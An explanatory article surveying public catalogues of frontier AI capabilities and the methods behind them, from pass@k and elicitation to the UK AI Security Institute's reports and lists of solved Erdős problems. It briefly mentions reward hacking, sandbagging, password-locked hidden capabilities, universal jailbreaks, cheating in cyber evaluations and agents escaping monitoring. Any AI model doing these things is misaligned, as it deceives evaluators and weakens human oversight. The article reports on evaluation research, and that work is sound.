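# Public lists of frontier AI capabilities: how they are compiled and how evaluators track what models can do

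## What is a model capability, and how is it tested?

Public lists of frontier AI capabilities record what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do. Some give examples, such as a theorem that a model proved. Others contain thousands of test scores, a single index number computed from many scores, or the findings of a government institute. Developers, research organisations, public bodies and individual volunteers compile them. A catalogue is any such list that someone maintains in public. Each entry in a catalogue gives a model, a task or test, the conditions and the result.

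Readers need some vocabulary to understand an entry correctly. Most of it concerns what "can" means for software whose output varies from one run to the next.

### Frontier models, capabilities and propensities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. Most frontier models are large language models, which developers train first to predict text, using very large amounts of it, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

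California's law SB 53 instead uses the amount of computation, covering "foundation models" whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises the law's definition of a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. An operation count is easier to write into a statute than an ability is, but it can miss capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Ability is therefore the better guide for deciding which models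 belong in a catalogue.

A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does so. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way when it has the choice. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 requests for a convincing fake invoice, but writes one the other time, has the capability to write fake invoices and a low propensity to do so.

Capability and propensity also affect a model's chance of success differently, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). A standard formula from psychometrics gives the probability of success on a task as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. In this formula, more ability never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity, too much and too little can both do harm, so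 the researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which puts the highest chance of success in between. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A model that does the arithmetic perfectly can still choose badly, taking the $10 if it is over-cautious or trying for the $500 if it is reckless. In tests on six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did separately, which suggests that an ordinary test score often reflects both.

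### Why "the model can do X" is incomplete

When users say "the model," they usually mean a system that includes much more than the model itself. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its core mathematical function. They treat everything around it as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the random sampling of each next word, hidden instructions from the developer, content filters, and tools. Changing any of these can change the result while the model stays the same.

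Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) say in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that a description of a test should specify, among other things, the model's name and version, whether it is a base model or a fine-tuned variant, the means of access, the settings, the tools and the computation budget. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* expresses the same idea as a formula in which a score is a function of model, settings, harness and scoring.

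"Model M can fix software bugs" is an incomplete claim. A usable one would be that version 2.1 of model M fixed 62% of 200 bugs on its first attempt at each, with a command line, no internet access and at most two million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt.

### One coding task, from prompt to score

In an invented example, a software library for reading dates rejects 29 February 2028, a valid leap day. An evaluator turns this bug into a test by saving the code as it was before the repair and writing a prompt that asks for the cause of the error and a fix that doesn't change how other programs call the library.

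A language model only produces output such as text, so the evaluator places it inside a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The scaffold sends the model the prompt and descriptions of three tools, for reading a file, editing a file and running a command. The model first outputs a request to read a file. The scaffold adds the file's contents to the conversation, and the model outputs another request. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the attempt uses up its budget.

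To score the attempt, a script runs 43 checks on the altered code and ignores whatever the model wrote about its own work. Before the repair, three of the checks failed because of the bug and the other 40 passed. The attempt scores 1 if all 43 pass and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test that takes its tasks from real problem reports in open-source projects, uses the same kind of rule, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide separates the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome. A flight-booking system may write at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Where no script can check the outcome, as with a research summary, a human expert or a second model grades the work against written criteria.

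A model's result on one bug is weak evidence of how well it programs in general, so the evaluator collects 200 such tasks. This fixed set of tasks and its scoring rule are together called a benchmark. A model that passes 124 of the 200 tasks scores 62%.

Whether 62% is impressive depends on how people do on the same tasks. To get a human baseline, the evaluator gives the tasks to professional programmers and records how many they pass and how long they take. A model that passes 62% is behind the programmers if they pass 80%, but well ahead if they pass 30%.

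The score also depends on elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance. The evaluator might reword the prompt, add worked examples, raise the token limit or replace a clumsy editing tool, ideally trying out these changes on tasks outside the benchmark. Such changes can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic describes a score that rose from 42% to 95% after the tasks and grading were corrected and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold.

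### One success and reliable success

Suppose the model repairs the leap-day bug in 20% of attempts. The probability that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Evaluators call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed pass^k.

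| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is the relevant number for a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, who can discard the bad proofs and keep a good one. A company that lets a model answer its customers can't discard bad answers this way, because each one goes to a customer. If errors are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time will get ten answers in a row right only about a third of the time.

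The 89% figure applies to a single task with independent attempts. If the model misreads the prompt in the same way each time, extra attempts help less. The formula also doesn't apply to an average over many tasks. A model could score 20% on a benchmark by solving a fifth of the tasks every time and the rest never, and its score after ten attempts would still be 20%.

Evaluators who want pass@k therefore run repeated attempts on each task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the observed success rate into the simple formula underestimates pass@k on average. The better method is to run n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n without replacement would include at least one success. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four successes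 in 20 attempts and k = 10, this method gives 96%, while the simple formula gives 89%.

Some entries record a single feat, such as a model finding a certain proof. This shows that the model succeeded at least once. Unless the entry also gives the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell whether the model can find the proof reliably or found it once in a thousand tries.

### What success and failure prove

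A model can do a task if there is at least one set of conditions under which it does the task reliably. Finding one such set is enough to show that the model has the capability, but a failure under one set doesn't show that the model lacks it, because the model might succeed under conditions that haven't been tried.

Harding and Sharadin explain this with a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but nobody would conclude that he had lost the skill. A model may likewise fail because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, a small budget or a habit of refusing, or because the test itself is faulty. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is a broken task. *The Elicitation Game* notes many cases in which people drew unsuspected capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.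 For that study, the researchers trained models to hide a capability until a password appeared in the prompt, then measured how well different techniques could bring it out without the password.

Failures provide limited evidence about what a model can do. If a model's true success rate were 3%, then 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A hundred failures therefore make a rate above 3% unlikely for that version, prompt, scaffold and budget. Concluding that the model cannot do the task also requires a reason to think that better elicitation would not have helped. Each serious effort at elicitation that fails strengthens that reason, but never makes it conclusive.

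The gap is widest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes these parameters, called weights, as the numbers that capture what a model has learned. Outsiders can train them further, so a test of the released version may miss what the model will do after that training. For that reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) measures an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through fine-tuning.

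A correct answer counts as success only if the model reached it by doing the task in question. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin propose checking that the answer changes when a relevant detail changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as "plus" replacing the plus sign.

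Two common faults, contamination and reward hacking, fail this check. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The leap-day repair may have been on a public website for years, in which case the model could be reproducing it from memory. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. If the scoring checks cover only the year 2028, a line of code that accepts only 29 February 2028 will pass them all and still reject 29 February 2032.

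How much evidence an entry needs depends on the strength of the claim. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. A few genuine successes are enough to show partial presence. Robust presence requires reliable success across the whole range of relevant tasks. Absence is the hardest to support, because an elicitation method that nobody has tried might reveal the capability.

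### Who wants capability records

Developers do not always know at first what their most advanced systems can do (Pillay, 2024, "AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up", *Time*). People outside the companies know less, and they want the information for different purposes.

The public mostly needs concrete, dated examples in plain language, with a sense of how often the model succeeds and what it costs to use. Much of the public's information comes from the companies selling the models, through launch announcements and system cards, which are documents reporting a model's test results and safety findings. A system card is often the only detailed account available when a model is released, and the developer decides what to include.

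Forecasters need results they can compare across years, but benchmarks keep saturating, which means the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains one way around this, which is to grade tasks by how long a human expert needs for them, so that easy and hard tests share a scale. The evaluation group METR built a well-known trend line this way.

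Even this scale depends on having tasks that models fail. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the uncertainty ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. Lewis (2026) argues more fundamentally in *General capability* that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which one unit always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability has this property.

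Safety evaluators want to know the most a model could do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it. A dangerous ability that appears once in 50 attempts may worry them, though a business customer would dismiss it as unreliable. They also have to find out why a model scored badly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on developers' practices, asks them to check whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance). Saturation is a bigger problem for safety evaluators than for other groups, because once a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score no longer shows the upper limit of what it can do. Developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and for some time they could cite tests their models failed as evidence that the models were below those thresholds.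 *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how that evidence was running out by early 2026.

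## Which public catalogues exist, and who keeps them?

Public catalogues of AI capability are mainly databases of test scores, system cards and periodic reports. They differ most in who runs the tests. A few organisations test models themselves, while others collect results, often from the companies that built the models. A figure that appears in several catalogues may therefore come from a single announcement.

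### Early trackers

Two early trackers date from 2017. One is the AI Index, which grew out of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and still appears every year. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now maintains it, as HAI's *Inside the AI Index* explains. The other is *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a notebook on the code-sharing site GitHub from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It plotted the best published scores on tasks such as image recognition and video games. Anyone could propose additions, but updates stopped within a few years.

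Papers with Code, which started in 2018, imported the Foundation's data. It also matched machine-learning papers with their code and used the scores in those papers to build leaderboards for thousands of tasks. The team joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2019, and Meta closed the site in July 2025.

Such projects are often poorly maintained. When the research organisation Epoch AI overhauled its own database, it noted in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) that some others were updated infrequently or had no maintainer.

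### Databases of test scores

Epoch AI (2024) opened its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024, with funding mainly from philanthropic grants and donations. The hub separates Epoch's own test runs from results collected elsewhere. For its own runs, Epoch uses the same documented settings across models and repeats most tests. It repeats GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, 16 times. For most of these tests, anyone can open a log of each prompt, answer and score. A check blocks automated visitors from the logs to keep the questions out of training data. Results for a new model often appear on the day of its release.

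Epoch AI's repeat runs sometimes produce different scores from the ones developers report. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the sampling settings.

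Even this database depends partly on developers for scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks used to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for each model's overall ability. Epoch ran 13 of them itself, took scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and took scores for the other 14 from developers. Most of those 14 are older tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so developers' scores matter more for older models than for the latest ones.

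Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs its own tests and combines some of the results into the Intelligence Index. Its *AI Model Evaluations* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine components. At least one, a set of long business tasks called AA-Briefcase, is private. Keeping a test private lowers the risk of contamination but prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it also runs tests that don't count towards the index, such as one of multilingual ability.

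The component tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index change as models get better at them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 had ten components and moved away from saturated knowledge tests towards business tasks. GPT-5.2 led that version with 51 points, which is not comparable with 51 points on version 5.0.1.

Vendor-run trackers and many small independent sites mostly repeat developers' figures. All the Benchmarks, for example, scrapes scores from official leaderboards and documentation, then averages them into a ranking. LLM Stats' *AI Benchmarks 2026* covers at least 528 benchmarks and advertises "independently verified" scores. Readers can look for the test logs behind that label before relying on it. There are too many benchmarks for a small site to rerun them all. One issue of The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed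 292 new ones. The first was a test of harmful-video detection, and the team that made the test also built the top-scoring system, which was marked "ours".

### Ranking by votes

Arena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by what people prefer. A visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from different models without seeing their names, and votes for the better one. The site uses thousands of these votes to calculate ratings like chess Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

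Small rating differences mean little. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the capability chapter of the AI Index. Under the usual chess rating formula, a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of votes.

The same chapter reports that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, and concludes that the gap between the two countries has effectively closed. The percentage is misleading because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing any predicted vote. A 39-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of votes, which supports the view that users see little difference but doesn't show that the models are equally good at hard tasks that few visitors try.

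Voters may also prefer a longer or better-styled answer to a more accurate one. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argue that a company can influence its own ranking by privately testing or swapping variants. They also showed that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the leaderboard, which Meta disputed.

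### System cards

A developer's system cards, read in order, also form a catalogue. Each card covers one model, or a few related ones, and appears with the release. The cards can contain results that no outside body could have produced by then, including tests of unreleased versions and of dangerous abilities.

The catalogues are hard to combine into one record. Developers use different prompting methods, which Stanford HAI says makes comparisons between models unreliable. Outside testers have also found lower scores than developers reported. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that leading companies are disclosing less than before. Nearly all of them report capability scores, but their reporting on safety and fairness tests remains patchy.

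Figures from system cards and launch posts spread to other catalogues. The AI Index takes scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company publications, and its publisher, Stanford HAI, states that it assumes company-reported results are accurate. The same score in a system card, a small tracker and the AI Index may therefore come from a single measurement.

### Annual reports

The 2026 edition of the AI Index, the ninth, came out in April and has more than 400 pages. Only one of its nine chapters covers general technical performance; others cover subjects such as the economy, medicine and public opinion. Epoch AI supplies some of its data.

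The strength of Stanford HAI's report is its long coverage. One chart follows tests from 2012 to 2025, showing each year's best score as a percentage of human performance on the same test. Stanford HAI writes that performance on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to close to 100% in a year. Here, "close to 100%" means close to the human baseline, not that models solved nearly every task. The same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

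Old data can also look current in a compilation this large. On Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, the chapter reports that no model had reached the human score of 74.4%. The leaderboard behind that statement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, second and included neither Gemini 2.5 nor GPT-5, so the statement was true of the models listed but was not evidence about the frontier in 2026.

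Another of the chapter's headline findings is that up to 42% of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid. The chart's label, "Precision@50", suggests that the figure is instead the share of 50 questions flagged by a detection method that were actually faulty. If so, it is a poor guide to the error rate of the whole test. This is a reason to trace AI Index figures to their original source before reusing them.

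The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments a shared summary of the evidence. The UK government commissioned it after the November 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

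More than 100 experts wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026), with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and by bodies including the EU and the UN. They ran no tests for it. The report describes systems that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and completed some programming tasks that take a person several hours, but failed at some seemingly simple tasks. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the experts also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

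Two other annual reports overlap with these. The investor Nathan Benaich has published nine editions of the State of AI Report and grades the predictions made in earlier ones. The latest, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), came out in October 2026. A committee of the World Internet Conference began a yearly series in November 2026 with *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026). The report's chart of capability gains relies on public benchmarks, developers' figures and data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI.

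### The UK's Frontier AI Trends Report

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes from the AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Unlike most periodic reports, it was written by the organisation that ran most of the tests. It was published on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Before the report, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

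The report covers language models released from 2022 to October 2025. Its subjects are cyber security, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of human control, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society. Most of the model tests used ten attempts per task. The main capability results are these:

| What the institute tested | Human yardstick | Early result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts scored 38% | About 40% below experts (2022) | Up to 60% above experts |
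| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Level of experience needed | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% success |
| Length of cyber tasks completed half the time | Experts' estimate of the time needed | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Experts' estimate of the time needed | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% success |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | None | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success |

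The percentages above and below experts are relative to the experts' own score. A model 60% above the expert baseline of 38% answers about 61% of the questions correctly, and one 40% below it answers about 23%. On a similar set of chemistry questions, the experts scored 48%, and models were overtaking them more slowly. Each set had more than 280 questions. The experts held PhDs or had equivalent professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy, so "PhD-level" is a slightly loose description of the baseline.

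The measures for cyber and software work are even less precise. Specialists estimated how long each task would take, and the AI Security Institute does not present those estimates as timed attempts. It also defines an apprentice inconsistently, as someone with less than one year of experience in the summary but one to three years in the glossary. The rise from under 9% to 50% on the same kind of task still shows a clear direction of change, whichever definition is used.

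Other experiments came closer to real use. People without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute checked some model-written plans in a laboratory. By late 2025, every frontier model it tested outperformed experts on troubleshooting questions about experiments, the best by almost 90%.

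The report also records failures. Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble a whole design. In a simulated computer network, they increasingly completed the easiest of an attack's first three stages but rarely the other two. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps of copying themselves onto other machines. A search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose.

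When the institute tested safeguards, it found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting around a model's restrictions across many harmful requests, for every system it tried. In some cases jailbreaking was becoming harder. One model took experts 10 minutes, while another released six months later took more than seven hours. The pages on society mostly cover how people use AI. For example, a third of 2,028 people surveyed in Britain had used it for emotional support or social contact in the previous year.

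The biggest omission from the AI Security Institute's report is the names of the models and companies. Many of its charts also show only the best result so far. The institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks so that the report can't be used as instructions for misuse, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the sensitive tests. The report is therefore good evidence of a general trend but nearly useless for checking a developer's claims about a particular model.

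The institute believes that its numbers may be too low. It often could not fine-tune the models, did not give them as much computation as they could use, and did not always build a scaffold for the task. In one cyber experiment, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a model's score by nearly ten percentage points. The report may also understate the speed of progress, because some data points dated to a model's first release come from later, improved versions. The institute used outside sources, the Artificial Analysis index and METR's measurements of task length, for one major finding, its estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

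### The main catalogues compared

| Catalogue | Keeper | Unit of entry | Who runs the tests | Update rhythm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking Hub | Epoch AI | One model's score on one benchmark | Epoch AI, outside leaderboards and developers | Often on the day of a release | Its own runs exclude models used only inside companies |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | One model's index score, with its components | Artificial Analysis | As models appear | Versions use different tests, some of them private |
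| Arena | Arena | One model's rating | Visitors, by voting | Continuous | Preference is not correctness |
| System cards | Each developer | One model | Mainly the developer | With each major release | The developer selects the results |
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | Best scores on each benchmark | Others, including developers | Yearly | Unchecked company figures and some old leaderboards |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts chaired by Bengio | A finding drawn from published evidence | Others | Yearly, with updates between editions | No tests of its own |
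| Frontier AI Trends Report | AI Security Institute | A trend in one domain | Mostly the institute | One edition, then posts on single topics | No model names |

### Why annual reports fell behind

A yearly report on AI can be out of date within months. When the first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering, were new and their importance was unclear. By October they were ordinary products. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that, in the meantime, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25%.

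The International AI Safety Report takes time to write because it has to satisfy more than 100 experts and an international panel, so the team added shorter "Key Updates". The first, in October 2025, dealt mainly with new capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The updates reduced the delay but did not eliminate it, because each still depended on research that others had already finished.

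Stanford HAI still publishes the AI Index every year. It warns that the scores describe early 2026 and that later models may have surpassed them, and it has expanded its discussion of the limits of benchmarks. It also publishes the raw data behind its charts, so others can extend a series before the next edition.

The UK's AI Security Institute planned regular editions of its Trends Report but had not published a second by 26 October 2026. It instead released posts on single topics, and several of its 2025 findings now need revision. In the first report, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 it wrote that the length was doubling every few months and that the pace had increased. Earlier models had struggled with the later stages of simulated attacks, but two newer models, the second of which was GPT-5.5,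 could complete one of the institute's simulations from start to finish. In July it estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Unlike the Trends Report, many of these posts name the models. They also show problems with the measurements, such as the cheating that a July post reports in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. On 2 December 2026 the institute published another trend study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, on whether people can still catch AI agents that misbehave. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute has published several cyber updates since the Trends Report, but its posts up to late October include no new results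 for the chemistry and biology question sets.

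## Are there lists of concrete things models have done?

When GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong asked whether anyone kept a list of the most impressive things frontier models could do. The user was preparing a talk for university students about whether they are "stochastic parrots", a critics' term for programs that recombine text without understanding it. The user wanted a list like the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna's collection of examples of "specification gaming", in which an AI system satisfies its instructions literally but misses their purpose. For example, a boat-racing program drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The user wanted things GPT-4 could do consistently, and thought the best examples would be ones that its training data could not easily explain.

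No well-known list of concrete things models have done covers every field. Good partial lists now exist in mathematics and codebreaking, where people had already published the problems they could not solve.

### Answers from the GPT-4 period

The LessWrong user planned to draw on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Microsoft researchers filled more than 150 pages with examples from an early version of GPT-4. The model wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, drew a unicorn in a programming language for technical diagrams, and explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The researchers tried to invent odd tasks that the model could not solve from memory alone. But they chose which conversations to print, and the public never had access to that version of GPT-4, so outsiders could not measure how often it succeeded.

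Jason Wei, then at Google, had published a longer list in November 2022. The list contained 137 "emergent" abilities, which are tasks that small models do no better than chance on and larger ones suddenly do well. Most of the items are tasks from existing benchmarks, so the list is more useful as an index of tests than as a set of examples for students. Other researchers later argued that all-or-nothing scoring had caused many of the sudden jumps. For example, if a model must get five digits right to score a point, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score jumps from 3% to 59%.

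### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems better address the worry about training data, since a model cannot memorise a solution that nobody has written. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many such problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a public website. Terence Tao, another mathematician, started a wiki page that tracks AI contributions to them.

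The early entries were less impressive than they looked. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column between October 2025 and early 2026, mostly by finding solutions that were already published. "Open" on the website meant only that a mathematician had looked for a solution and not found one.

Some later entries are much harder to dismiss. According to Physics World, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years, and the model solved it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe many of the Erdős problems that AI solved as obscure, with solutions close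 to well-known techniques, but they treat the unit distance conjecture and two others as famous problems whose solution marked a turning point.

Lists of solved problems do not give a success rate, so Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems to measure it. The Decoder reported that in early 2026 the database showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems.

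Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a list of problems chosen in advance. *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes single results such as the unit distance disproof as an "existence proof" and offers the collection as a "denominator" for them. Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board graded their importance from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". The list had 50 problems by the end of July 2026.

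Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard because there are so many possible grids, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. This method excludes most of mathematics, where the goal is a general proof rather than a specific object. Epoch AI also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, which would make it impossible to solve them all.

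Codebreaking has a similar resource in "Unsolved Historical Ciphers", a list that Satoshi Tomokiyo keeps online. Tomokiyo's blog Cryptiana records one addition from October 2025, a letter of 12 May 1657 from the French statesman Le Tellier to the Marquis de Castelnau, posted with a transcription so that others could try to solve it. The list is more persuasive as a test of AI because it was not designed to be one. Within a year, general-purpose models were solving items of this kind. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) covered one case in September, and in October Tomokiyo told the news agency AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since the middle of that month.

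### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published by far the largest set of examples, 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which form 372 families of related results. A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

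Unusually, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried: about 4,000. The 372 families are about 9% of that total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the families as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes roughly 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

Even this rate is approximate. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved more problems. The difficulty of the other 3,600 or so problems is also unknown. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.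 Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would make the list more useful than adding another hundred successes would.

About 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In November, the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers had Lean code. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

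OpenAI estimated that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. Only ten results came with their prompts. For the rest, outsiders cannot tell how much the prompt's wording helped, although thezvi reports that OpenAI mostly used a single prompt telling the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

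### Keeping a list of failures

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, recommends the opposite kind of list. He advises people and organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI almost manages but still fails in their own experiments, and to retest those tasks whenever a new model appears (quoted in Willison, 2024). His example in 2024 was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery.

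With this method, people choose the tasks before they know which ones the next model will solve, so a model's maker cannot pick tasks to suit the result. The list also focuses on tasks at the boundary of what models can do, where a new model is most likely to make a visible difference. The keeper has to save the exact prompt, the tools and the standard for success. Judges may also become more lenient over time, so for a mystery story the keeper would need to save the earlier failed attempts and have someone compare them with the new one without knowing which is which.

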